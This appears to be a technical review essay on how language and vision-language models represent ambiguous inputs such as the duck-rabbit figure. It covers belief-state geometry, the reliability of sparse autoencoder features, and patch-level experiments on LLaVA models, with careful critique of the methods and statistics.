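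Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but the change-of-mind score was not higher in the tasks on gender bias and logic. OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the wrong answer (the big city) in its middle layers and the right answer (the capital) in its later ones. The small GPT-2 favoured the wrong answer in all layers, while the very large Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right answer in all layers.

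Some independent evidence supports treating layers as time. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) compares the predictions at each layer with measures of human reading. Early layers match how long people's eyes rest on a word, while later layers match a slower task in which people choose between two continuations. Still, each layer has its own weights and runs once per token, so a reversal between layers resembles a single revision more than an alternation. In the capitals result, "Chicago" may be more strongly associated with Illinois than the actual capital is, and the layers that retrieve the capital may come later. That would be a simpler explanation than two rival readings.

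Successive tokens give a longer timeline, but the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. In a model like LLaVA, a question placed after the picture therefore can't change the vectors the language model has already computed for the image patches. A change of interpretation can appear only at later positions.

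In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 300, then more from one centred on 700. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700, but their spread widened at the change and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model therefore went through a period of uncertainty instead of switching directly from one confident prediction to another.

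The evidence changed in that experiment, so the result shows updating rather than switching. A test for switching would have to add tokens that favour neither reading, such as filler. The model's own answer doesn't qualify, because once the model has written "duck", that word is part of the input and supports the duck reading.

Repeated samples are the weakest substitute. A model may answer "duck" 70 times out of 100 and "rabbit" 30 times, but the forward pass is deterministic, so the activations that lead to the first word are the same in all 100 runs. The answers vary because the software samples them from one fixed distribution, and the activations differ only after the sampled words do. By contrast, a person who reports a duck on 70 percent of trials may have been in a different state each time.

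Determinism has a practical limit, because different builds of the same software can round the last digit differently. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) ran the same training and analysis code on Linux and Windows. The continuous results agreed to four decimal places, but in a poorly trained sparse autoencoder, one feature passed a threshold on Windows but not on Linux. Such differences matter only for cases already very close to a boundary.

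To find a tipping point, a researcher has to change the input slightly, for instance by shifting the drawing a few pixels, fading the rabbit's mouth or rewording the question. An abrupt jump in *a* and *b* would suggest commitment, and a smooth change would suggest graded belief. Hysteresis, in which the tipping point depends on the direction of the change, could appear in a sequence of pictures within one prompt but not across separate runs, because each run starts afresh.

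### Competition that comes from arithmetic

Tipping points and suppression are easy to find in output probabilities even when the network contains neither. Suppose "duck" has a logit of 5, "rabbit" has a logit of 4, and all other words are negligible. The probability of "rabbit" is

e⁴ / (e⁵ + e⁴) = 0.27.

If the logit for "duck" rises to 6, the probability of "rabbit" falls to 0.12, even though its own logit has not changed. The formula divides by a total that includes both words, so raising one word's logit lowers the other's probability.

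The same formula turns steady changes in logits into abrupt changes in probability. If the logit for "duck" rises evenly from 0 to 8 while "rabbit" stays at 4, the probability of "duck" goes from 0.02 to 0.98, and almost half of that change happens between logits of 3 and 5. A graph of the probability would appear to show a tipping point even though the logit rose at a constant rate.

Measuring inside the network avoids only some versions of this problem. A single probe that divides 100 percent between duck and rabbit still forces one to fall when the other rises, so each reading needs its own probe. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. If the vector has length 10 and a rabbit component of 3, the rescaled component is 0.30. Adding enough duck signal to lengthen the vector to 12 lowers it to 0.25. Later layers then receive a weaker rabbit signal, but unrelated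 features shrink by the same proportion. Inhibition specific to the rabbit would lower its signal more than it lowers unrelated features.

Some sparse autoencoders introduce competition between features that may not exist in the network. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* most active features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. If several duck features become stronger, a rabbit feature can fall out of the top *k* even if the network represents the rabbit as strongly as before.

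### What averages hide

Suppose that *a* and *b* both average 0.5 over a thousand slightly different versions of the duck-rabbit. The network may have both readings at half strength every time, or it may choose one completely and choose differently from picture to picture. The covariance distinguishes the two cases:

cov(*a*, *b*) = mean(*ab*) − mean(*a*) × mean(*b*).

If both readings always have strength 0.5, the product *ab* is always 0.25, so the covariance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. With all-or-none choices, one of the two strengths is always zero, so the product is always zero and the covariance is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

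Graded belief can give a covariance in between. If the small changes spread the probability of a duck evenly from 0 to 1, both means are again 0.5 and the covariance is −1/12, or about −0.08. A noisy form of commitment could give the same number, so plotting the individual pictures is safer than relying on any single statistic. The pictures should also have similar contrast, because a clearer drawing may strengthen both readings and add a positive covariance that can hide competition.

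Averages over positions are misleading in the same way. Averaging over all the image patches that Takatsuki and colleagues examined would make both readings appear active together, even if no single patch contained both.

### Graded belief without rivalry

Training a model to predict text gives it a reason to carry both readings with weights attached, without any competition between them. Consider text from a hidden Markov model, a machine that is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with probabilities that depend on the current one. A reader who sees only the tokens can't know the state, and the best available substitute is a probability for each one. Researchers call this list of probabilities the belief state. If η is the current belief and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting token *x* while moving from each state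 to each other state, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

Suppose the hidden states are "duck" and "rabbit". The machine emits the letter Q with probability 0.8 in the duck state and 0.3 in the rabbit state, and then stays in the same state with probability 0.9. A reader who starts at 50:50 gives the duck a probability of 0.68 after one Q and 0.78 after two. The rabbit's probability falls to 0.22 only because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

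In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for such beliefs in a small transformer trained on the output of a three-state machine. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs for this machine form a fractal. A linear map from the 64-dimensional final residual stream reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs across inputs, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so fitting a map was not enough to produce the fractal.

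Another of their machines emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Several of its belief states predict the same next token but different tokens later on. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that didn't affect its next prediction. The researchers could recover the full belief only from all the layers together. If a vision-language model stores a rabbit reading this way, someone who checks only the last layer will conclude that the model has committed to the duck.

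Belief updating proceeds one token at a time, whereas a transformer's attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer handles this mismatch. Attention starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, giving more distant tokens less weight. The resulting sums only approximate the correct beliefs and form a different fractal. The feed-forward step then brings them close to the correct beliefs. A measurement taken between the two steps would detect both readings, but at strengths that do not match their probabilities.

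Large language models that were not trained on data from hidden Markov models show similar patterns. Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model. They then changed the belief at the last ten positions, and the next-letter predictions shifted to match the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not produce the same shift.

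In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude more sceptically that language models approximate the belief from a short window of letters instead of updating it over the whole history. They could also decode the correct belief from Qwen-3-1.7B, but a weighted summary of the last few letters had the strongest and most consistent effect on its predictions. Similarly, Balcells and colleagues found that the typical predictions of their main model were about as accurate as those of a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, though the model's activations seemed to hold more information than its output used.

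Ordinary text is a harder case because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known one. While Gemma-2-2B wrote text, he steered it at each token along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The active direction moved step by step around a ring, staying at each position for about 20 tokens. He then trained a small transformer on the text and probed it for the correct belief about the active direction. The probe reached an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 on a control model whose training text had jumped between the eight directions in any order. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the current direction, and only the remaining 0.08 reflects knowledge of how the directions follow one another.

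Jerpelea's study also shows how averages can mislead. When he averaged the activations for each of the eight directions, the averages formed a clear ring in the correct order. But just after a change, the activations still carried traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour on the ring, and this alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When he repeated the analysis using only tokens from before the first change in each document, only a weaker ring remained, but the true order fitted best among all 2,520 possible orderings.

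There is good evidence that transformers carry weighted beliefs in controlled settings, and some evidence that they do in more natural ones. Graded belief should therefore be the default explanation when both readings appear in a network. Graded belief weakens a reading only as much as the input warrants, whereas mutual inhibition exaggerates small differences, so a claim of rivalry needs evidence of that extra suppression.

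That comparison requires a correct probability, so it can be made for an artificial machine but not for the duck-rabbit image. The closest substitute is how often people see each animal first, but there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on captions to match those frequencies.

### An order of evidence

Five findings, in increasing order of difficulty, would build a case for competing readings and then for switching.

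1. **Both readings are decodable from the same layer and position.** This finding is compatible with every hypothesis except early commitment and strict switching.

2. **Both are stronger or more frequent than on unambiguous controls.** The controls should include plain ducks and plain rabbits, and Agate's study of bistable images shows how much can depend on them. They should also include a picture of a duck next to a rabbit. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why with the features "red", "green", "apple" and "pear". If all four are active, the picture could contain a red apple and a green pear or the reverse. Active duck and rabbit features could likewise mean one ambiguous animal or two ordinary ones. An untrained network is a useful control as well, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports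 that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible findings in networks with random weights.

3. **Each reading affects the output.** In Qwen-3-1.7B, Dai and colleagues could decode the belief from the first three layers, yet in the task that depended most on it, replacing the entire activation there did not move the prediction to the new belief. In OLMo-2-1B the replacement failed at every layer. A failure of this kind is not conclusive, because Balcells and colleagues found that later layers sometimes undo a change made in early ones. A success needs care too. When Sarfati and colleagues pushed activations halfway along a straight line from "centred on 300" to "centred on 700", the predictions were centred on 500 but far too spread out. The model's normal states lie on a curve, and the straight line had left it. Half a duck plus half a rabbit may similarly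 be a state that the network never enters by itself.

4. **Strengthening one reading weakens the other before the output layer.** The test is to add the duck direction at one layer and measure the rabbit with a separate probe at a later one. A random direction of the same length shows how much of the loss comes from rescaling. Graded belief predicts some loss as well, so only a loss larger than the change in probability points to inhibition.

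5. **The dominant reading changes under a fixed input.** A reversal across layers or across neutral tokens would count, but different answers from repeated sampling would not. To resemble rivalry in people, the dominant reading would also have to change back.

The causal tests don't depend on the tests for competition. Two readings could each affect the output without weakening each other, which would be coexistence without competition.

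### How far to trust sparse autoencoder features

Much of the evidence on ambiguous inputs comes from sparse autoencoders, so their error rates matter. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the best recovered 43 percent. The recovered features were almost all common ones, so the lack of a feature for an unusual reading is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent that reading.

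The same researchers trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features looked, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Good scores on such tests therefore can't show that a normal autoencoder's features are the ones the network uses, though those features may still be meaningful.

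Searching through thousands of features also produces matches by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical filter to the 512 most active features in one layer of the small model Pythia-70M. For each feature, he generated an artificial copy that keeps the correlations with other features but has no link to the label (whether a film review is positive). A feature passed only if it predicted the label clearly better than its copy did. At a target of 10 percent false discoveries, 129 of the 512 passed. Some of the other 383 may still be relevant, because the filter can miss weak signals, but a researcher who picks features by correlation alone will include many that carry no information about the property being studied.

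An autoencoder feature can point in the right direction and still never activate. Bal trained autoencoders on a toy network that represents 22 known features in 8 dimensions. A well-trained autoencoder had a closely matching direction for all 22, but two of the matches never activated when their feature was present. In a deliberately poor autoencoder, the nearest match failed to activate for 17 of the 22. When Bal repeated the work with fully reproducible code, 18 features had a close match in the poor autoencoder and 3 of those matches did not activate, so the rate varies a lot between training runs.

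The two silent matches in the good autoencoder arose because the toy network had stored pairs of features as opposite ends of one direction. The autoencoder learned a single feature for each pair, and because its features can't go below zero, that feature responded to one member and never to the other. Pushing the feature the opposite way still produced the missing member in the output. A network could store two mutually exclusive readings in the same way, since a belief split between two readings, with weights that add up to 1, needs only one direction. The autoencoder would then show an active duck feature and no rabbit feature, however close the two readings were, whereas a linear probe could measure the balance between them.

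## The duck-rabbit in LLaVA: competing image regions and a single answer

Early tests of vision-language models on bistable images examined only the models' answers. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested twelve models on 29 such pictures, each in 121 versions that differed in brightness, tint, resolution or rotation. For each picture, the researchers offered two labels, such as "two faces" and "a vase", and measured which one the model rated as more probable.

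Most models clearly preferred one reading of each picture. Rotating the picture often changed how strong the preference was, while brightness, tint and resolution had little effect on most models. The wording of the labels mattered more than most of the image changes. When the researchers replaced the labels with synonyms, the average probability of the duck reading rose from 61 to 81 percent. For a picture that can be seen as either a grimacing face or a beggar, the face reading rose from 26 to 94 percent. Panagopoulou and colleagues suspect that the rare word "panhandler" in one of the new labels caused this increase.

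The panhandler result shows a weakness of the method. A model gives a low probability to a label with rare words whatever the picture shows, so the scores depend on both its reading of the image and the frequency of the words. Most models showed similar preferences even when the picture was altered so heavily that it became a single colour. Comparing scores for the same words on slightly different pictures avoids this problem, because word frequency stays the same. Takatsuki and colleagues took this approach in September 2026 with their five LLaVA models.

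### Rotation, red circles and verbal cues

The famous duck-rabbit drawing may have appeared in the models' training data with a caption naming both animals. None of the five models recognised it as an illusion when asked to describe it, but Takatsuki and colleagues also generated 50 new pictures as a precaution. They used a method from *Visual Anagrams* (Geng, Park and Owens, 2023) that relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt.

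At every step the generator estimates the noise twice, once for the upright picture with the prompt "drawing of a duck head" and once for the picture turned by 90 degrees with the prompt "drawing of a rabbit head". The software turns the second estimate back and averages the two:

noise = ½ [ε(x, duck) + R⁻¹ε(Rx, rabbit)],

where *x* is the current picture, ε is the generator's estimate and R is the rotation. Removing this average pushes the picture towards a duck in one orientation and a rabbit in the other. The method works for rotations because random noise is still random noise after a turn, so the generator gets the kind of input it learned to handle.

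Takatsuki and colleagues made 100 pictures this way and kept the 50 that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, named correctly in both orientations in at least four of five attempts. The pictures may not look ambiguous to humans at the angles in between, because no people judged them. For each picture, they also made a control in the same style with a duck and a rabbit side by side, then erased one animal or the other to make single-animal controls.

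The researchers told the models to list every animal and began each reply with "I see a". They rotated the *Harper's* duck-rabbit one degree at a time and recorded the next-token probabilities. A slight turn could reverse the models' preference for the duck. Depending on the LLaVA model, 40 to 44 of the 50 generated pictures also reversed at a clear crossover angle, and the combined results cover only those. The controls with two animals showed no such reversal, so it isn't a general effect of tilting a picture.

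A red circle drawn near the duck's beak also shifted the answer towards words for the duck, and one near the rabbit's mouth shifted it towards words for the rabbit. People's eye movements follow a similar pattern. In *Eye-movement patterns for perceiving bistable figures*, Hsu and Chen (2025) found that people look at different parts of the duck-rabbit depending on which animal they see, and that their gaze moves before their perception flips. Masking the region an observer was attending to made perception flip more often.

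Models outside the LLaVA family matched people less consistently. Takatsuki and colleagues tested four of them. A circle near the rabbit's mouth favoured the rabbit in two, and the other two showed no clear match with people. The five LLaVA models share the image encoder CLIP, which earlier research had found to be sensitive to red circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

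Verbal hints also affected the answer. "It starts with 'r'" and "It's Easter" both made the rabbit more probable, though hints about the first letter had larger effects than hints about meaning. The hints had much less effect on control pictures, which showed only the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the letter hints gave the hinted animal a probability of 23 to 43 percent on ambiguous pictures, but only 3 to 5 percent on the controls. When the picture showed a rabbit, the hint "d" mostly produced other animals starting with "d", such as deer, dogs and donkeys.

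Takatsuki and colleagues conclude that the hints bias a competition between the readings that the image supports. But the same result could arise if a hint simply added a fixed amount to the logit for one reading, whatever the picture. Suppose a hint adds 3 to the logit for "rabbit". On an ambiguous picture where "rabbit" trails "duck" by 2, the probability of "rabbit" rises from 0.12 to 0.73. On a picture of a plain duck, where "rabbit" trails by 8, it rises from 0.0003 to 0.007. The hint would appear to work only on ambiguous pictures, even though it changes the logit by the same amount on both.

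Some of the effect also seems to come from loose association, because the hint "It's not Easter" did not reverse the preference for the rabbit that "It's Easter" had produced.

### One object, one animal

To measure exclusivity, Takatsuki and colleagues used beam search, which follows several of the most probable replies instead of only one, and added up the probability of the replies that named more than one animal. On the generated pictures near their crossover angles, this share was about 10 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3 percent or less for the other four models. On the controls with a duck beside a rabbit, it was at least 98 percent for all five, so the models could list two animals when there were two. Even when the researchers started the reply with "I see a rabbit", the models were more likely to end the sentence than to continue with "and".

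The models also mostly counted the ambiguous animal as one object. When the researchers asked how many objects were in the image, the probability of "1" was between 0.88 and 0.99 for the original drawing and for the generated pictures. For the controls with two animals, the probability of "2" was between 0.87 and 0.99.

This could explain why the model names only one animal without assuming that one reading suppresses the other. If the model represents the picture as a single object, "a duck and a rabbit" is a wrong description, no matter how active both readings are. A model that follows the instruction to list every animal should then name only one.

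The raven-bear image provides a partial test. It is a black-and-white design like a yin-yang symbol, and viewers can treat either of its regions as the figure and the other as the background. Two animals can therefore fit into it more easily than into the duck-rabbit, where both readings use the same region. The models' answers differed widely:

| Model | Probability of counting one object | Share of probability on naming several animals |
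|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 43% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 45% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.84 | 0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0% |

The two models most confident in a single object never named both animals, while the other three did so about half the time. But this comparison covers only one picture and five models, and the three that named both animals are also the only ones built on the language model Vicuna. Some other property of Vicuna could explain why they were less confident and why they named both.

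Stating in the prompt that there were two animals also weakened the tendency to name only one. On the generated pictures, this raised the share for naming several animals to between 37 and 56 percent in the two LLaVA-1.5 models. It had a smaller effect on several others and almost none on three of the four models outside the LLaVA family. Some of these models therefore name one animal by default but can name more.

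### From image patches to a word

Since each layer adds to the residual stream, the final logit for a word is roughly the sum of the layers' contributions. Takatsuki and colleagues used this to divide the logits for "bird" and "rabb" (the first token of "rabbit") among the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both logits rise sharply from about layer 20, and both persist to the output. In layers 20 to 26, the attention step contributes strongly, mostly from the image patches.

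An attention step has many heads that gather information separately. The heads that contributed most to "bird" attended to different parts of the drawing from those that contributed most to "rabbit". This suggests that the two readings draw on different regions, but attention maps alone can't show that these heads produce the answer. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating a single head in the same model mostly had no significant effect, probably because many heads carry information from image to text.

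Groups of heads can have a larger effect. Agate describes work on AmbiBench, a collection of 2,238 ambiguous images, in which amplifying a group of heads raised the accuracy of the small model InternVL3-2B from 29 to 42 percent.

The strongest evidence for two readings comes from the image patches. Takatsuki and colleagues applied the logit lens to each patch at every layer and labelled the patch with the word that reached the highest probability at any layer, if that probability exceeded 0.1. Searching all the layers makes sense because a patch may be unreadable in the early ones. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the patches covering a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward.

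In the duck-rabbit image, the bird patches and the rabbit patches roughly matched the regions that the heads attended to. When the researchers set the vectors of one animal's patches to zero before passing them to the language model, the probability of that animal's word fell almost to zero. Each reading therefore depends on its own part of the picture.

Setting a vector to zero is a crude intervention because the network may never receive such a vector in normal use. But studies of ordinary photographs that used other replacements support the result. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), replacing an object's patches with an average image vector made all three tested models worse at both naming and locating the object. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that removing an object's patches and their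 neighbours, about 33 in all, harmed identification much more than removing 40 random patches.

As the drawing turned or the red circle moved, the answer also tended to shift from "rabbit" toward "bird" when the number of bird patches grew relative to rabbit patches. This is a correlation, but together with the ablation it is good evidence that changes to the picture affect the answer through the image patches.

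Verbal hints have to work differently, because the question comes after the picture and can't change the patches' vectors. Takatsuki and colleagues expected a hint to change which patches the model attended to, but found that this explained little of the hint's effect. In attention, each text position computes a query and each image patch a key, and a patch receives more weight the better its key matches the query. They took a run with a useful hint and replaced its text queries with those from a run with the useless hint "It starts with 'x'". This swap should have removed most of the useful hint's effect if the hint worked by redirecting attention to the image, but it removed only about 3 percent.

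Other interventions showed that information from the hint reaches the last token mainly in layers 15 to 20. Most of the image evidence arrives later, in layers 20 to 26. The simplest explanation is that the hint and the image make largely separate contributions to the logits, as in the addition example above. Hsu and Chen conclude that what people see depends on where they look. LLaVA differs, because a hint can change its answer with almost no change in which parts of the image it attends to. The query test covered only three of the five models, because the other two use a form of attention that the researchers' code couldn't handle.

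To study exclusivity inside the network, the researchers copied single patches from the two-animal control into the ambiguous picture. A few patches greatly increased both the probability of "2" relative to "1" as the object count and the probability of "and" relative to a full stop after the first animal. Most of these were neither bird nor rabbit patches, and most were not the patches that the logit lens decoded as "2". *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* also reports such number words in background patches and tentatively attributes them to the language model's own processing.

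Counting and exclusive reporting therefore share some of their causes, but this doesn't show that the count determines the report. A patch that indicated a second animal would raise both measures even if neither influenced the other. In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some patches strongly affected "and" but had little effect on the count, so the count can't fully explain the report in that model.

### Competition without evidence of suppression

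Takatsuki and colleagues describe the two readings as competing. Their results establish that both readings are present and that each affects the output, but not that strengthening one weakens the other inside the network. Both logits rise over the same layers, as one would expect if the network added up the evidence for each animal and the choice between them came only from the final comparison of words.

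A small extension of the patch ablation could test whether the duck reading suppresses the rabbit reading. After removing the duck's patches, one would measure the logit for "rabbit" rather than its probability, which will rise anyway when the probability of "duck" falls. If there was suppression, the logit should rise more than it does after removing the same number of background patches. The study reports no such measurement.

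The evidence for each animal lies mostly in separate patches of the image, and the two sets of evidence meet at the last token, where the model chooses its next word. Agate found features for both animals in the image encoder, before the language model begins, but how those features interact later remains open. All the models that Takatsuki and colleagues tested, including the four outside the LLaVA family, are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so current frontier models may handle these pictures differently.

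### Why asking again does not test for switching

Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't address switching. They also warn against testing for it by asking the model several times. A request to "look again", an added "wait" or a higher sampling temperature can change the answer, but the model still uses the same fixed encoding of the picture.

The timing of the changes would be wrong too. Suppose that a model answers "duck" with probability 0.7 each time it gets a fresh prompt. The chance that a run of "duck" answers lasts exactly *n* prompts is

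P(n) = 0.7ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.3.

Runs of one are the most common (30 percent), followed by runs of two (21 percent) and three (15 percent), whereas Levelt's observers rarely had very short dominance periods. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) draws a testable prediction about the Necker cube from this contrast. If a persistent internal state produces the switches, the most common dominance time should be well above zero and long periods should tend to follow long ones. Independent resampling would produce neither pattern, because earlier draws don't affect later ones.

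Repeating the question in the same conversation is no better, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. The model may also change its answer only because the user seems dissatisfied.

Panagopoulou and colleagues treated their many altered images as a loose substitute for the passage of time, and suggested that video models might provide a better one. Takatsuki and colleagues propose models that select which part of an image to examine. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. After each step of written reasoning, the model can answer or give the coordinates of a region to enlarge. The software crops that region from the original picture and adds the crop to the model's input, and the model continues. On a test of fine detail in large images, accuracy rose from 71 to 90 percent. A successor, *DeepEyesV2*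 (2025), learned to combine several tools as it reasons.

Given the duck-rabbit, such a model could zoom in on the beak and favor the duck, then zoom in on the rabbit's mouth and switch to the rabbit. The image encoder processes each new crop, so the model would get new visual evidence each time, much as a person does after moving their eyes. But the earlier crops stay in its input, so evidence for both animals would accumulate, and the model might settle on one answer instead of alternating. Its training may also encourage it to settle, because Zheng and colleagues rewarded correct final answers, with a bonus if the model had zoomed in, and gave no reward for returning to a rejected reading.

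Even a model that did alternate might only be following its latest crop. That would resemble the effect of the red circle, except that the model would have chosen the region itself. To test this, researchers could record the crops a model chooses and replay them to a second copy in a different order. If the second copy's answer always matched the last crop, the crop would be determining the answer. It would be more interesting if the model, without any new instruction, kept choosing crops that favoured whichever animal it had just rejected. Researchers could then use the mask from Hsu and Chen's experiment to hide each region after the model had enlarged it, and check whether the model's reading changed more often, as people's did.

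## Two readings in the image encoder, one in the caption

Takatsuki and colleagues traced the duck and rabbit readings through LLaVA's language model. In a June 2026 paper, Agate looked one stage earlier, at the vectors that the image encoder passes to the language model, to see whether they already favour one reading. Agate used LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, one of the five models that Takatsuki and colleagues tested.

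### Captions with and without a forced choice

Agate assembled 83 ambiguous pictures: 29 from Panagopoulou and colleagues, 53 from AmbiBench, and one computer-drawn Necker cube. Ma, Jiang and colleagues introduced AmbiBench, a much larger collection, in *What Do VLMs See?* (2026). LLaVA wrote 40 captions for each picture, 3,320 in all, in reply to neutral prompts such as "What is in this image?" The language model Qwen3-8B sorted the captions by whether they named one reading, the other or neither. Its labels agreed with human checks at least 95 percent of the time, though each check covered only 30 captions.

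The dominance score of a picture is the difference between the shares of captions that name each reading. If 36 of 40 captions say "duck", 2 say "rabbit" and 2 name neither, the score is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. The average score over the 83 pictures was 0.56. Agate calls a picture "default-dominant" if its score is above 0.5 and fewer than a fifth of its captions name neither reading. Thirty-eight pictures meet both conditions, including most of the duck-rabbits.

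At the other extreme, as noted earlier, LLaVA named a reading for ten pictures only when the question offered it two. At least 95 percent of its neutral captions for these pictures named neither reading. Under the forced choice, the answers for seven of them split at least 70 to 30, and Agate calls these pictures "force-dominant". The answers for the other three, all Necker cubes, split almost evenly, and Agate calls these "force-balanced". The remaining 35 pictures fall between the two extremes and have no label.

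Agate concludes that the model had information about both readings all along and did not report it under the neutral prompt. The forced choice is weak evidence for this. A model asked to choose between two options usually picks one, even if the picture is no help, and guessing would produce an even split on the Necker cube. A 70 to 30 split could come from the words alone, since Panagopoulou and colleagues found that preferences between labels mostly survived when the picture was reduced almost to a single colour. Asking the same question about a blank picture would show how much of the preference depends on the image, but Agate does not report that control.

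The paper compares the two prompts to Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction, in *Philosophical Investigations*, between seeing a picture and seeing it *as* something. In this analogy, the neutral prompt corresponds to asking what the model sees, and the forced choice to asking what it sees the picture as. Agate claims only that the gap between the two kinds of answer has the same structure, not that LLaVA has visual experiences. The analogy is loose, because a person who sees the duck-rabbit as a rabbit can usually say so without hearing the word first, and a forced choice will get an answer even from someone who sees neither animal.

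### From control pictures to two pools of features

To look for the unreported readings, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's second-to-last layer, which is the one that LLaVA's language model reads. The training data were patches from 200,000 web images, and the autoencoder reproduced 93 percent of the variation in images it had not seen. The procedure then had five steps, which are easiest to follow for the duck-rabbit:

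1. Collect control pictures that support only one reading. Agate produced most of them with an image generator and checked each by hand, which left 26 ducks and 27 rabbits.
2. Average each of the 65,536 features over all the patches of a control, and score how well it separates the two animals. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a random duck activates the feature more than a random rabbit does, with ties counting as half. A duck feature needed a score of at least 0.85 and more than a trace of activity on ducks.
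3. Rank the surviving features by how well they separate their animal from 10,000 random patches of web images, and keep the best 15. These form the duck pool. Another 15 form the rabbit pool.
4. For each ambiguous picture, average the 15 activations in each pool.
5. Compare each average with a threshold. For the rabbit pool, the threshold is the median activation on the duck controls, and for the duck pool it is the median on the rabbit controls. If both pools exceed their thresholds, both readings count as active.

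Step 2 first gave wrong results because of a tie-breaking error that could easily affect other studies. More than 99 percent of the autoencoder's outputs are exactly zero, so most features have many ties. Agate's original code broke ties by row order, and the duck controls came first. If a feature was zero on all 53 controls, the code ranked the ducks 1 to 26 and the rabbits 27 to 53, which made the feature look perfectly selective for rabbits. The code found 9,848 candidate features for the rabbit and only 208 for the duck. Giving tied values the same average rank fixed the problem, and a feature that is zero on all controls now scores 0.5.

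The corrected scores have a median of at least 0.997 in every group of pictures, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. For a feature unrelated to the animals, a score of 0.85 would be more than four standard deviations above 0.5, and even a search through 65,536 features should produce less than one such match per animal.

The backgrounds are a bigger concern. Agate generated the animals in pond and field settings. If the ducks were mostly on ponds and the rabbits mostly in fields, features for water and grass would also separate the controls almost perfectly. Agate found that the pictures that activated each feature most divided cleanly by animal, but most of those pictures were the controls, so the same would be true of a water feature.

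### How often an ordinary duck would pass

This analysis used 69 of the 83 pictures, those from the six kinds that had controls for both readings. Both pools were active on 50 of the 69, or 72 percent. Agate concludes that both pools are usually active in the encoder.

Many unambiguous pictures would pass the same test, though. A plain duck will almost certainly exceed the threshold for the duck pool, because Agate chose that pool's features for responding to ducks. The threshold for the rabbit pool is the median of the plain ducks' activations, so about half of all plain ducks would exceed it too and count as having both readings active. So would about half of all plain rabbits.

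This assumes that Agate took the median over pictures, as the results section suggests. The methods section could also mean a median over features. Most features are probably close to zero on pictures of the wrong animal, so that threshold would be lower and even more plain ducks would pass. Agate describes the threshold as the level that pictures of the other animal can reach by chance, but a median is the level they typically reach. A threshold at the 95th percentile would have let through only about one plain picture in twenty.

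With a base rate of one half, the results look like this:

| Pictures | Both pools active | Expected if half pass | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 | 6 | 0.0002 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 | 7 | 0.0009 |
| Young-old woman | 7 of 8 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| Face-vase | 7 of 16 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Schroeder stairs | 1 of 4 | 2 | 0.94 |
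| All | 50 of 69 | 34.5 | 0.0001 |

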